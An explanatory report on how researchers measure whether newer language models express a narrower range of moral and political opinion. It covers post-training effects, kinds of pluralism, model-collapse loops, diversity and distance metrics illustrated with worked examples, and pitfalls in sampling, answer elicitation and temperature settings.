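# Do newer language models represent a narrower range of moral and political opinion?

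## What it means for a model to hold a distribution of opinions

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, word by word, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and people ask them about abortion, immigration and the death penalty. Developers release new models every few months, and each one can change which opinions a large public hears and how varied they are. Researchers study this by giving successive models survey questions, political tests and moral dilemmas, then comparing the answers with one another and with those of surveyed people. In this field, a model's "opinions" are the answers it gives, whether or not it believes anything.

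### From word probabilities to opinion shares

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model assigns .44 to "all", .33 to "the" and smaller probabilities to "your" and "that". To write, the program running the model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, computes new probabilities and draws again. It answers questions the same way. The training text contains many questions followed by answers, so an answer is a likely continuation of a question.

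A good model answering "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" puts a high probability on "Charles". It divides its probability among several answers to a question such as "Do you favour or oppose the death penalty for murder?", because the people who wrote the training text disagree about it. Someone who asks a model the death penalty question 100 times, each time in a fresh conversation, might get 20 replies of "favour", 50 of "neither" and 30 of "oppose". (These shares, like all those for the death penalty below, are invented.) Those shares are the model's *opinion distribution* on that question. A poll also produces a distribution, but by asking many people once each instead of one model many times. The poll's shares can serve as the *human reference* for the model's.

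A model that has had only this training in prediction is a *base model*, and the share of its answers that express each opinion should roughly match that opinion's share in its training text. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) explains that training penalises the model for giving the actual next word a low probability, so the total penalty is lowest when the model gives each continuation the probability with which it occurs. If 30 per cent of the people who write about the death penalty online oppose it, the model predicts best by giving opposition a 30 per cent probability. People who write online are not a representative sample of the public, so a model that matched the web perfectly could still match opinion polls poorly.

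Base models make poor assistants, so developers put them through *post-training*. Laubrock (2026) describes the usual stages in *Represented but misread*. The model first learns to imitate example dialogues (supervised fine-tuning) and then learns, for instance, to favour the better of two candidate answers (preference tuning). *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model, describes a further stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

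Supervised fine-tuning still rewards matching proportions, but the proportions are those of dialogues that a developer chose. The later stages do not reward it. If raters prefer a cautious answer about the death penalty to a committed one in six comparisons out of ten, a model rewarded for giving the preferred answer does best by always giving the cautious one, unless something else in the training prevents this. Sorensen and colleagues found a pattern of this sort in older models, all long since replaced. For the seven-billion-parameter Gemma, the distance between the model's answers and those of Americans on a set of international survey questions rose from 0.36 before post-training to 0.52 after it, where 0 would be a perfect match. The distance also rose in nearly every other pair of models they compared before and after post-training.

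A separate question is whether post-training erases views or only stops a model from offering them. Under the superficial alignment hypothesis, an influential view that Laubrock describes, a model learns what it knows during its first training, and post-training mainly teaches it format and style. If that is right, opinions that disappear from a model's everyday answers may remain in the model, and a user might recover them by asking differently.

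A *release* is one version of a model that a developer puts into service. A *lineage* is the succession of releases in one developer's family, such as GPT or Claude. One name can cover several releases. "GPT-4", for example, covered several dated versions, three of which appear in the single year of chatbot logs that *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) analysed. Developers also sell models of one generation in several sizes or price classes, called *tiers* below, such as GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. Tiers can behave quite differently. In a pilot test, Laubrock had both of these models judge whether German chat messages came from an AI. The larger model's confidence ratings ordered the messages at or above chance level, and the smaller model's ordered them below it. Comparing last year's flagship with this year's small model therefore measures a change of tier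 as well as a change of release.

### Four quantities that move separately

The invented answers from earlier were 20 "favour", 50 "neither" and 30 "oppose". If "favour" counts as +1, "neither" as 0 and "oppose" as −1, the average is −0.10, a slight lean against the death penalty. That average is the model's *position*, though some researchers use the most common answer instead, which here is "neither". *Within-model spread* is how much the hundred answers vary among themselves. If the next release answered 5, 80 and 15, the average would still be −0.10 and the most common answer would still be "neither", but the share of answers that take a side would fall from 50% to 20%, a change that would not be visible in a study that tracked only averages.

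Position can also change while spread stays the same. If the next release answers 30, 50 and 20, its average crosses zero to +0.10, but its spread is unchanged because the shares for and against have swapped places. Most public argument about the political bias of chatbots is about position, and a finding that models have moved left or right does not by itself show whether their range has narrowed.

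*Between-model spread* is how much models differ from one another. Suppose ten developers have one model each, and five of the models always reply "favour" while the other five always reply "oppose". The average over the ten is 0, and no model varies in its answers. If all ten successors always reply "neither", the average is still 0 and each model still gives only one answer, but the models no longer differ. Someone who consults several chatbots to hear different views would no longer get them. A researcher who followed only one developer's models would see a change of position but miss the loss of differences between models.

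That leaves the *reachable range*, the views a model voices when told to answer as a particular person. For example, a model might be told to reply as a retired prison warden who supports executions, then as a Quaker who opposes them. An earlier release may argue each side as instructed, while a later one may reply "neither" both times. If answers to the plain question stay at 20, 50 and 30, only the reachable range has shrunk. A model can also do the opposite, always saying "neither" when no viewpoint is specified but arguing either side fluently when told to.

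### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues proposed three standards for calling a model pluralistic, and later work has kept their vocabulary. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, use it to classify 70 works and illustrate it with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

*Distributional pluralism* means that a model is as likely to give each answer as a stated population is. If 50 per cent of residents want a broad expansion, 30 per cent an expansion with exemptions and 20 per cent no change (Wu and Bodhwani's invented figures), the model should give those answers in the same proportions. This standard constrains both within-model spread and position, since a model that matches a population's shares also matches its average.

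*Overton pluralism* means that a single answer includes the whole range of reasonable views. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population agree with it. On car-free streets, a response that met this standard would set out all three options. A model could repeat that response word for word every time, and its within-model spread would be zero even though no view was missing. None of the four quantities measures variety within a single answer, and neither does a multiple-choice poll.

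*Steerable pluralism* is the ability to answer from a perspective that the user specifies. It corresponds to the reachable range, with the added condition that the answers represent the perspective faithfully. As Wu and Bodhwani point out, a model can respond strongly to a demographic label and still produce a stereotype of the group, so a change in the output does not show that the new answer is accurate.

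None of these standards covers between-model spread, because each describes a single model. Sorensen and colleagues use it to argue for pluralism, citing earlier work according to which unfairness increases when many decision makers rely on the same algorithm.

A claim about distributional pluralism also needs a stated population, because the choice can determine the result. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, in which 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other choose option A. A model that reverses these figures is badly wrong about both groups but exactly matches the overall 50–50 split. They add that a concentrated distribution may be appropriate where the reference population strongly agrees. A narrow set of answers is therefore not evidence of a fault unless we know how widely people's own answers vary.

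### Why a narrowing might compound

A chatbot with a narrower range of opinion than its predecessor affects the people who use it. The larger worry is that later models will learn from its output and become narrower still, since the web is the largest source of training text and a growing part of it now comes from models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates from a sample of 5.1 million pages that about 24 per cent of webpages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 in the two years before. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* gives 35 per cent, but only for English-language pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and without Visokay and colleagues' correction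 for the errors of AI detectors. Neither figure measures the share of model-written text in training data. A developer who favours well-linked sources takes in less of it, since Visokay and colleagues put the share of pages with AI text at 11.6 per cent on the most central, heavily linked sites and 27.5 per cent on the least central.

Rare views can be expected to disappear first because a finite sample of text can miss them entirely. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) works this out for a simple model that counts short runs of words. If each generation of text consists entirely of samples from a model fitted to the previous generation, the expected share of a rare form stays the same, but a form missing from one batch is lost permanently. In a batch of 100 draws, a form with a 1 per cent share has about a 37 per cent chance of being missed, while the chance for a form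 with a 30 per cent share is almost zero. This kind of loss is usually called "model collapse", and *Argument Collapse* (2026) describes it as a loss of the tails of the distribution.

For opinions, bad luck of this sort is probably a minor danger, because training corpora are so large that any view with a noticeable following will appear in them. A systematic lean in the models would do more damage, and *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) names post-training as the most consistently identified source of flattened output. A made-up example shows how such a lean could build up. Suppose that models voice a minority view half as often as the text they learned from, and that half of all new text comes from models. A view that starts at 20 per cent then falls to 15 per cent in the next generation of text. If the people who write the other half keep voicing it at 20 per cent, the decline soon levels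 off at about 13 per cent. If they instead start to voice it only as often as it appears in the text they read, its share keeps falling, to about 11 per cent and then to about 8.

None of this is a forecast, since Riis does not claim that large language models follow his equations. He also shows that the outcome depends on what people publish. Selecting for quality, correctness or novelty can preserve richer structure that indiscriminate reuse would gradually remove. Developers could also filter out machine-written text, but *Position: The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) warns that this may also remove the less frequent views of marginalised groups. The experiments covered later test what happens when researchers train models on model output.

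The loop can also include people, since what they read from chatbots may come back in what they write. Around half of US adults say they use AI chatbots, and 24 per cent of all US adults say they do so daily, according to Pew Research Center. Qiu and colleagues looked for this effect in 837,989 logged conversations, measuring the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. The trend in variety turned downward at all three GPT version changes that the data allowed them to test. Over the whole period, though, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5. The researchers call their evidence preliminary and are not certain why the drops occurred. The study is also only indirect evidence about models' answers, because it measured users' messages.

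### Why some narrowing is wanted

Much of the variety in a base model's answers is not worth keeping. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a mathematics problem, where a diverse range of wrong solutions is undesirable. It also shows a base model replying to a question with a block of computer data. Removing such replies lowers any measure of variety without removing any opinion.

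There is also a case against matching the public's distribution of opinion on contested questions, though it is less clear-cut. A model that did so would voice hateful views as often as the public holds them, which Sorensen and colleagues list as a limitation of the distributional standard. They add that randomness is undesirable where an operator needs tight control over what a system produces, as in customer support. Someone who asks about the death penalty once also gets only one draw from the distribution, and under perfect distributional pluralism that draw might be a one-sided argument from either camp. An answer that lays out the main views would serve this person better, even if everybody else received the same one, but it risks false balance if it gives a fringe position as much room as a well-supported one.

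Lake and colleagues argue that post-training has largely exchanged variety between answers for a range of views within each answer. They put 434 short questions on controversial topics to a base version of Llama 2 and to its chat version, taking five answers to each. The chat version's answers were far more alike and about eleven times as long on average. They also presented both sides much more often, whereas the base model mostly answered with a plain yes or no. On another 50 open-ended questions, the material found only in the base model's answers tended to be unhelpful. Lake and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent loss of diversity is explained by quality control and by combining several views in one response. Their evidence comes from small models of the Llama 2 generation, and they used GPT-4 to judge stance, coverage and helpfulness. Because GPT-4 is itself post-trained,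 it may well rate the kind of answer that post-trained models give as more helpful.

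## How the spread of opinions is measured

Researchers use several formulas to compare models' opinions with the public's, and the choice of formula can affect whether a newer model counts as closer to the public than an older one. In an invented example, a poll asks whether the government should spend more on defence. Ten per cent of the public answer "definitely not", 20 per cent "probably not", 30 per cent "probably" and 40 per cent "definitely". The older model, asked the question many times, gives those answers 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the time, respectively. The newer model answers "probably" every time.

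The new model clearly has the narrower range, but it is also closer to the public's average and would score better than the old model on at least one widely used measure.

### Entropy and the effective number of answers

Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is. The formula is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answer i and Σ is the sum over all the possible answers. (An answer with a share of zero adds nothing.) Logarithms to base 2 give the result in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats; one bit is about 0.69 nats. A model that always gives the same answer has zero entropy, and one that splits evenly between two answers has one bit. The maximum for K answers is log K, when all of them are equally common. In the defence example the public and the old model both have 1.85 bits, and the new model has none.

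Bits are hard to read as amounts of opinion. A model with eight equally common answers has twice as many as a model with four, yet its entropy is only half as large again (3 bits against 2). Exponentiating undoes the logarithm:

effective number of answers = exp(H), with H in nats

Ecologists use the same quantity to count species and call it Hill-Shannon diversity. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) uses it to count the claims that models make, partly because its scores can be compared as ratios. A model that scores 20 is effectively twice as diverse as one that scores 10. In the example, the effective number of answers is 3.6 for the public and the old model (just under four because some answers are more common than others) and 1 for the new model.

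Entropy can be higher on questions that offer more answers. To make questions comparable, *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) divides entropy by its maximum, log K, where K is the number of answers offered. This normalised entropy runs from 0 to 1 on every question. For the public in the example, it is 0.92.

All three versions depend only on the sizes of the shares, not on which answers have them, so the old model gets the same score as the public while giving roughly the opposite answers. The order of the answers doesn't affect the score either. A model that splits its answers evenly between "probably" and "definitely" has one bit of entropy, the same as a model that splits them evenly between "definitely not" and "definitely", although most people would say the second model shows a wider range of opinion.

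A model can also have high entropy because it does not understand the questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US Census Bureau questionnaire about facts such as health insurance and employment. When they averaged each base model's answers over the possible orders of the options, normalised entropy was close to 1 on every question. The entropy of people's answers varies far more from question to question. For example, people are split almost evenly between male and female, but most say they have not given birth in the past year. A newer model could therefore have lower entropy than these base models because it understands the questions better, without representing a narrower range of opinion.

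### Variance, and its ratio to human variance

When the answers have an order, researchers can number them and compute the variance,

σ² = Σ pᵢ (xᵢ − μ)²

where xᵢ is the number of answer i and μ is the average. The square root σ is the standard deviation. The public's average in the defence example is 3.0 and its variance is 1.0. The old model has an average of 2.0 and the same variance, so the ratio of its standard deviation to the public's is 1. The new model has the public's average exactly, and a ratio of 0.

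A study that compared only averages would therefore find the new model perfect. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder case, in which models repeated a 2010 experiment on Korean shoppers' purchases of instant noodles. Some models matched the human averages well, but for the number of packets bought, every model was further from the human distributions than a crude baseline that used the same pooled human distribution in every experimental condition.

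Variance grows when answers move to the ends of the scale. A model that gives each of the four answers a quarter of the time has a variance of 1.25. If its successor drops both middle answers and splits evenly between "definitely not" and "definitely", the variance rises to 2.25 while the effective number of answers falls from 4 to 2. Someone tracking only variance would report a wider range of opinion. The formula also treats the step from "probably not" to "probably" as equal to the step from "probably" to "definitely", and nothing in a poll guarantees that.

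The ratio of model spread to human spread is easy to interpret. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reports it for four public datasets in which models had answered as particular survey participants. In three of them, the models' answers varied less than people's, with median ratios of standard deviations of 0.63, 0.58 and 0.49. In the fourth, a political survey from the 2016 US election, the median ratio was 0.99. These figures describe variation across simulated people, so they are closer to the reachable range than to the within-model spread of a model that is asked the question without being given a participant to imitate.

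A ratio of 1 may be too high a target, because part of the human spread comes from people answering inconsistently. In one of the four datasets, the same participants answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and Ahn and colleagues estimate that 39 per cent of the variance around each question's average was noise that did not persist. A model that reproduced only the lasting differences between people would have a ratio of about 0.78 (the square root of 0.61). The ratio in that dataset was 0.58, so noise accounts for some of the shortfall but probably not all of it.

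A ratio near 1 can also mislead in the other direction. Shuffling a model's answers among the people it is imitating would leave the spread unchanged but assign every prediction to the wrong person. Something similar happened when an earlier team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' own past answers. Ahn and colleagues calculated that the spread rose from 63 to 93 per cent of the human figure, but the model became worse at predicting how a given person would depart from the average on a given question. In the political survey, the ratio was nearly 1, but the model's predictions accounted for only 11 per cent of the variation in how far people's answers lay from the average.

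### Jensen-Shannon divergence

Entropy and variance describe one distribution at a time. To say how far a model's distribution lies from the public's, researchers need a measure that takes both. The basic one is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log (pᵢ / qᵢ)

which is zero when p and q are identical. It becomes infinite if q gives no share at all to an answer that p contains. This makes it useless for going from the public to the new model, which never says "definitely". It also changes when p and q trade places.

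The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with m, the average of the two:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

An equivalent formula, easier to compute by hand, is the entropy of the average distribution minus the average of the two entropies. In bits, the result ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. For the public and the old model, the average distribution is 25 per cent for each answer. Its entropy is 2 bits, and subtracting the average of the two entropies, 1.85, leaves a divergence of 0.15. For the public and the new model, the average distribution is 5, 10, 65 and 20 per cent, and the divergence is 0.49. By this measure, the new model is more than three times as far from the public as the old one.

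Some papers report the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, called the Jensen-Shannon distance, and the choice affects how large a change looks. The Gemma figures given earlier, which *Position* found to rise from 0.36 to 0.52 with post-training, are distances. As divergences, they would be about 0.13 and 0.27, so the value would roughly double.

Jensen-Shannon divergence penalises errors on rarely chosen answers only lightly. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts in Security* (2026) compared models with surveyed security experts using both this divergence and a score based on chi-square, which divides each squared difference by the share of people who gave the answer. The models consistently looked closer to the experts on Jensen-Shannon divergence, because they reproduced the general shape of the answers but gave too much weight to rare options. In an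 invented example, 1 per cent of people choose option A, 49 per cent B and 50 per cent C, while a model gives 11, 44 and 45 per cent. One minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence is then 0.96, while the chi-square score, 1/(1 + χ²) computed on these shares, is 0.50, where 1 is a perfect match on either measure. Which measure is better depends on whether an elevenfold exaggeration of a fringe view matters for the purpose at hand.

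### Wasserstein distance and the OpinionQA alignment score

Like entropy, Jensen-Shannon divergence does not depend on the order of the answers. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) explains why this matters for opinion polls. If everyone in a survey answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is nearly right and one that always answers "not at all" is as wrong as possible, but a measure that ignores order puts both at the same distance from the survey results.

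They use the 1-Wasserstein distance instead. One way to picture it is as piles of earth standing on the points of the scale, where the distance is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other. Work means the amount of earth times the number of steps it travels. On a numbered scale there is a short formula:

W(p, q) = Σ |Fᵢ − Gᵢ|

Here Fᵢ is the share of p that gives answer i or any lower-numbered answer, and Gᵢ is the same for q. For the public these running totals are 10, 30, 60 and 100 per cent, and for the old model they are 40, 70, 90 and 100. The differences are 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0, so W is 1.0. The new model's running totals are 0, 0, 100 and 100 per cent. Its differences from the public are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0, so W is 0.8.

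OpinionQA, the set of Pew poll questions that Santurkar and colleagues assembled, comes with an alignment score built on this distance:

alignment = average over questions of 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of answers other than refusal, so the largest possible distance, from one end of the scale to the other, is N − 1 steps. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The old model's alignment score is 1 − 1.0/3, or 0.67. The new model's is higher, at 1 − 0.8/3, or 0.73, even though it no longer gives three of the four answers.

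The table adds a third model, which picks among the four answers at random.

| | Public | Old model | New model | Random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of answers 1 to 4 (%) | 10/20/30/40 | 40/30/20/10 | 0/0/100/0 | 25/25/25/25 |
| Average answer | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Effective number of answers | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Variance | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence from public (bits) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
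| Wasserstein distance from public | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Alignment score | 1 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

The new model scores better because the Wasserstein distance combines errors of position with errors of spread. The old model has the right spread in the wrong place, so much of its distribution has to move along the scale to match the public's. The new model has no spread, but it always gives the public's median answer, the single answer with the smallest average distance from everyone's. A rising alignment score can therefore accompany a wider range of opinion, an unchanged one or a complete collapse, and a measure of spread is needed to tell which.

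An experiment with a small model separates the two kinds of error. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) adjusted the temperature of the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities without changing how it ranks the answers. Using one temperature for all OpinionQA questions lowered the average Wasserstein distance between the model's and people's answer distributions from 0.22 to 0.17, and using the best temperature for each question lowered it to 0.11. The second adjustment isn't a practical remedy because it requires the human answers in advance. But it suggests that about half of this model's distance came from probabilities that were too sharp or too flat, rather than from how it ranked the answers. Fine-tuning on human distributions did about as well, with a distance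 of 0.13 on questions held back from training.

The random model's score of 0.83 is the more troubling figure, since it is higher than both of the others even though random answers express no opinion. The score is high because this public is fairly evenly divided. If 10 per cent of the public said "probably" and 90 per cent said "definitely", the same random answers would score only 0.53. So when a model answers more or less at random, comparing its scores across groups of people mainly shows which groups are the most divided.

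Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that this explains much of what earlier studies reported. When they applied OpinionQA's score to 60 US demographic groups, models tended to be more "aligned" with groups whose answers were closer to an even split. Base models' apparent affinity with moderates, Protestants, Catholics and people on low incomes fits this pattern, because these groups' answers were the nearest to random within their categories. The objection is strongest against claims about whose views a model holds. It is weaker when two releases are compared against the same population, although the newer model could still score lower simply because its answers are less random.

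If a model always gives the same answer, its distance from the public is the average number of steps between people's answers and its own, which grows as people disagree more. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) found this pattern for GPT-3.5, whose Wasserstein distance from survey respondents rose with the entropy of their answers. The loss of alignment will be concentrated in questions on which people disagree, so an average over many questions can hide a narrowing of the model's answers if the set includes plenty on which people largely agree.

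The score treats refusals and hedges differently, which matters for models that avoid taking sides. Santurkar and colleagues leave refusals out of the distance and report them separately, because "refused" has no position on the scale. A model that declined the defence question 95 times in 100 and said "probably" the other five would have the same alignment as one that said "probably" every time. Where the last option is a hedge such as "neither", the researchers place it at the average of the other positions, which is 2.5 on a four-point scale. A model that always hedged would be 1.0 away from the public in the example, as far as the old model with its mirror-image opinions.

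The Wasserstein distance also requires answers that have an order, and the answers to a question such as "Which of these is the most important problem facing the country?" have none. For open questions like this, Jo uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. In the defence example it would be 0.4 for the old model and 0.7 for the new one, so the old model is closer, as it is under Jensen-Shannon divergence.

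### Separating spread within models from differences between them

The variety in the pooled answers of several chatbots combines within-model and between-model spread. Entropy allows an exact division between the two.

Let p̄ be the average of the distributions of n models. Jensen-Shannon divergence extends to any number of models as the average of KL(pⱼ‖p̄), where pⱼ is the distribution of model j. Each of these terms is Σ pⱼ log pⱼ − Σ pⱼ log p̄, with the sums running over the answers. Averaged over the models, the first part becomes minus the average entropy within models, and the second part, with its minus sign, becomes the entropy of the pool. Rearranging gives

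entropy of pooled answers = average entropy within models + Jensen-Shannon divergence between models

If two models each answer "favour" half the time and "oppose" half the time, each has one bit of entropy and they do not differ from each other, so the pool has 1 + 0 = 1 bit. If one model always answers "favour" and another always answers "oppose", each has zero entropy but they differ completely, so the pool has 0 + 1 = 1 bit. The pooled answers alone cannot distinguish these cases, but a person who uses a single chatbot would hear both views in the first case and only one in the second.

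When diversity is expressed in effective numbers, the within-model and between-model parts are multiplied rather than added. The pool holds two effective answers in both cases, either because each model gives two effective answers and there is effectively one distinct model (2 × 1), or because each model gives one and there are effectively two distinct models (1 × 2).

The between-model term cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of models. Three old models can contribute at most 1.58 bits, so comparing them with ten new ones would be uneven, because the larger group has a higher maximum. Researchers must also decide how much weight to give each model. Equal weights describe the models available, while weighting by number of users describes the answers the public receives. If nine in ten users choose the model that always says "favour", the pooled entropy of the two opposite models drops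 from 1 bit to 0.47. The identity still holds with unequal weights if every term uses the same set of weights.

Researchers can apply the same division to different wordings of a question. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, presented each moral scenario in six forms (three templates, each with the two possible actions in both orders). They report the average entropy within a form and a consistency score, equal to one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence between forms. Together, these measures distinguish a model whose answers vary within every form from one that answers consistently within each form but changes its answer between forms. If a newer model stopped changing its answer with the wording, its pooled entropy would fall, but few people would consider that a narrower range of opinion.

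### Too few answers

Developers of commercial models often do not give access to the underlying probabilities, so researchers estimate the shares by asking a question repeatedly. A small sample tends to miss the rarer answers, which makes a model look narrower than it is. For a question with K answers that the model sometimes gives, and n samples, a standard approximation for the average shortfall is

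true entropy − measured entropy ≈ (K − 1) / 2n nats

With four answers and ten samples, the measured entropy is too low by about 0.15 nats on average, and with 100 samples by about 0.015. If a researcher sampled the old model from the defence example 100 times and an identical "successor" only ten times, the effective number of answers would be about 3.5 for the old model and 3.1 for the successor. The apparent narrowing would be due entirely to the difference in sample size. The approximation behind these figures is rough when there are very few samples. For example, two samples from a model that splits 50/50 between two answers match half of the time, so the measured entropy is 0 bits half of the time and 1 bit otherwise. The average is 0.5 bits, while the true entropy is 1 bit.

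Differences between models are subject to the opposite error and are overestimated. If two identical models, each equally likely to give either of two answers, answer once each, they disagree half of the time, and the between-model term averages 0.5 bits. The within-model term is always zero because each model gives only one answer. A study that asks every model once will therefore attribute all the variety it finds to differences between models.

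Sampling every model equally often does not fully solve the problem, because small samples understate the spread of opinion more for a varied model than for a uniform one. In a poll with four options, a researcher can add (K − 1)/2n to the estimate, where K is the number of options and n is the number of samples, or collect more samples. With essays and other free text, K is unknown because nobody knows how many distinct views a model might produce.

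If a narrow model has 10 equally common views and a broad one has 100, a sample of 50 answers from each will contain, on average, almost all of the narrow model's views but only about 40 of the broad model's. The observed ratio is therefore about four to one, when the true ratio is ten to one.

Wright and colleagues deal with this by comparing samples that are equally complete instead of equally large. They measure completeness by coverage, a concept from ecology, which here means the share of a model's output that belongs to claims already in the sample. In the imagined case, coverage is over 99 per cent for the narrow model and about 40 per cent for the broad one. If the researcher cuts the narrow model's sample to five answers, its coverage also falls to about 40 per cent, and the sample contains about four views. The broad model's sample contains forty, so the comparison gives almost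 exactly the true ratio.

In practice coverage has to be estimated, and the evidence for it is the number of claims that turn up only once or twice. The estimator is

coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)

where n is the number of claims in the sample, f₁ is the number of distinct claims that occur exactly once and f₂ the number that occur exactly twice. Many one-off claims are a sign that more remain unseen. A sample of 100 with 40 one-off claims and 10 that occur twice has an estimated coverage of 0.60, while one with 5 of each has 0.95. Wright and colleagues compute this for every model on a topic, find the lowest value, and randomly discard claims from the other samples until all of them match it. Only then do they calculate Hill-Shannon diversity.

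With this procedure, one poorly covered source determines how much data is kept from all the others. Wright and colleagues had this problem with their baseline, web search results, which had much lower coverage than any model. They did not reduce the models' coverage to match, so their figure for the diversity of search is a lower bound. The coverage estimate also depends on recognising when two sentences make the same claim. If a program fails to match a paraphrase with the original, it can count each as a claim that appears only once, which makes the sample look less complete than it is.

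## How answers are collected, and what can imitate a narrowing

Every measure of spread starts from how often a model gives each answer. Researchers have four main ways to obtain these frequencies, and they do not all measure the same thing. How a company runs its model and how a researcher phrases a question can also change the frequencies, and some of these changes look exactly like a narrowing of opinion.

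### Four ways to obtain the shares

One way to collect answers is to read the model's token probabilities. The researcher gives the model a question with options lettered A to D, reads the probability of each letter as the first token of the reply, and rescales the four probabilities to add up to 100 per cent. This avoids sampling error, but even developers who give access to the probabilities may limit that access. OpenAI's interface, for example, returned only the 20 most likely tokens when Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) wrote *Survey Response Generation*. The method also covers only the first token of a reply. If a model would normally begin with "People disagree about this", it gives little probability to any of the letters, and the rescaling hides that.

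Repeated sampling, as in the death penalty example, comes closest to what users receive, because the answers include refusals and hedges and reflect the provider's settings.

Researchers can also ask the model to estimate other people's opinions, such as the percentage of Americans who would choose each option. These estimates may differ from the model's own answers. A model that always says "neither" about the death penalty may still give accurate percentages for the American public. A newer release could therefore give more accurate estimates than its predecessor while its own answers cover a narrower range.

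The last method uses personas. Each prompt describes a person by traits such as age, state and party, and asks for that person's answer. The researcher repeats this for hundreds or thousands of descriptions that match a survey's participants, then adds up the answers. Most of the spread comes from differences between the descriptions, so the method measures the reachable range. But it doesn't guarantee any spread. When Moon and colleagues repeated the instant noodle experiment with ten models, every simulated shopper in four of them bought noodles under every promotion, while the real participants declined about 5 per cent of the time.

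The choice of method can reverse a result. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues combined personas with eight ways of extracting an answer, and collected 32 million simulated replies from ten open models to four American and German surveys. Stated percentages generally came closest to the answers of real demographic groups, and token probabilities did worst. For the 2025 German election, the total variation distance from the real groups, which ranges from 0 to 1, was about 0.30 lower with stated percentages than with first-token probabilities. For the 2016 US election, the gap was 0.03 and not statistically significant.

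Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, found the opposite ranking. They asked GPT-3.5, a model long since replaced, whether texts were offensive or abusive, and compared its answers with those of human annotators. On texts about Brexit, the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the annotators was 0.14 with stated percentages and 0.04 to 0.05 with sampling or token probabilities. Most of the advantage came from texts on which the annotators all agreed, where sampling often gave unanimous answers too but the stated percentages were less decisive. Stated percentages may therefore work well on questions that divide people and badly on questions where people agree, although the two studies also used different models and tasks.

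Comparisons across releases can mislead if researchers collect answers differently for each model. For example, a researcher who has token probabilities for an old model but only sampled replies for its successor might mistake the difference between methods for a difference between releases.

### Temperature and reasoning

Changing the temperature directly changes the spread of answers, even though the model stays the same. At temperature T, the program running the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the earlier death penalty replies (20 per cent "favour", 50 "neither" and 30 "oppose") were single words given at temperature 1. Their effective number is 2.8. At temperature 0.5, the shares become 10.5, 65.8 and 23.7 per cent, and the effective number falls to 2.3. At temperature 0, every reply is "neither".

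Requesting the same temperature from every model does not ensure that they all run at it, because many services ignore the request. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models for single words ("Name a tree") at a requested temperature of 1 and then again at 0. Only 58 gave noticeably less varied answers at 0, as they should if the setting took effect. The answers of the other 47, which included every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on, varied as much as before. For those models, the temperature reported in a paper is only what the researcher requested, not evidence of how the model ran.

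The figure of 47 may be somewhat too high, because a model whose answers already vary little can't reduce that variety much. Parikh counted a model as compliant if the number of different answers per attempt fell by at least 0.05 over four attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 started with only about 1.2 different answers in eight attempts, so it could hardly have met that threshold.

A setting that has no effect on one of the models can bias a comparison in either direction. Suppose an older release applies the requested temperature and its successor doesn't. If the researcher requests 0, the successor will look more varied. If the researcher requests 1.5, the older release's answers will spread out and the successor's won't, which looks like a narrowing.

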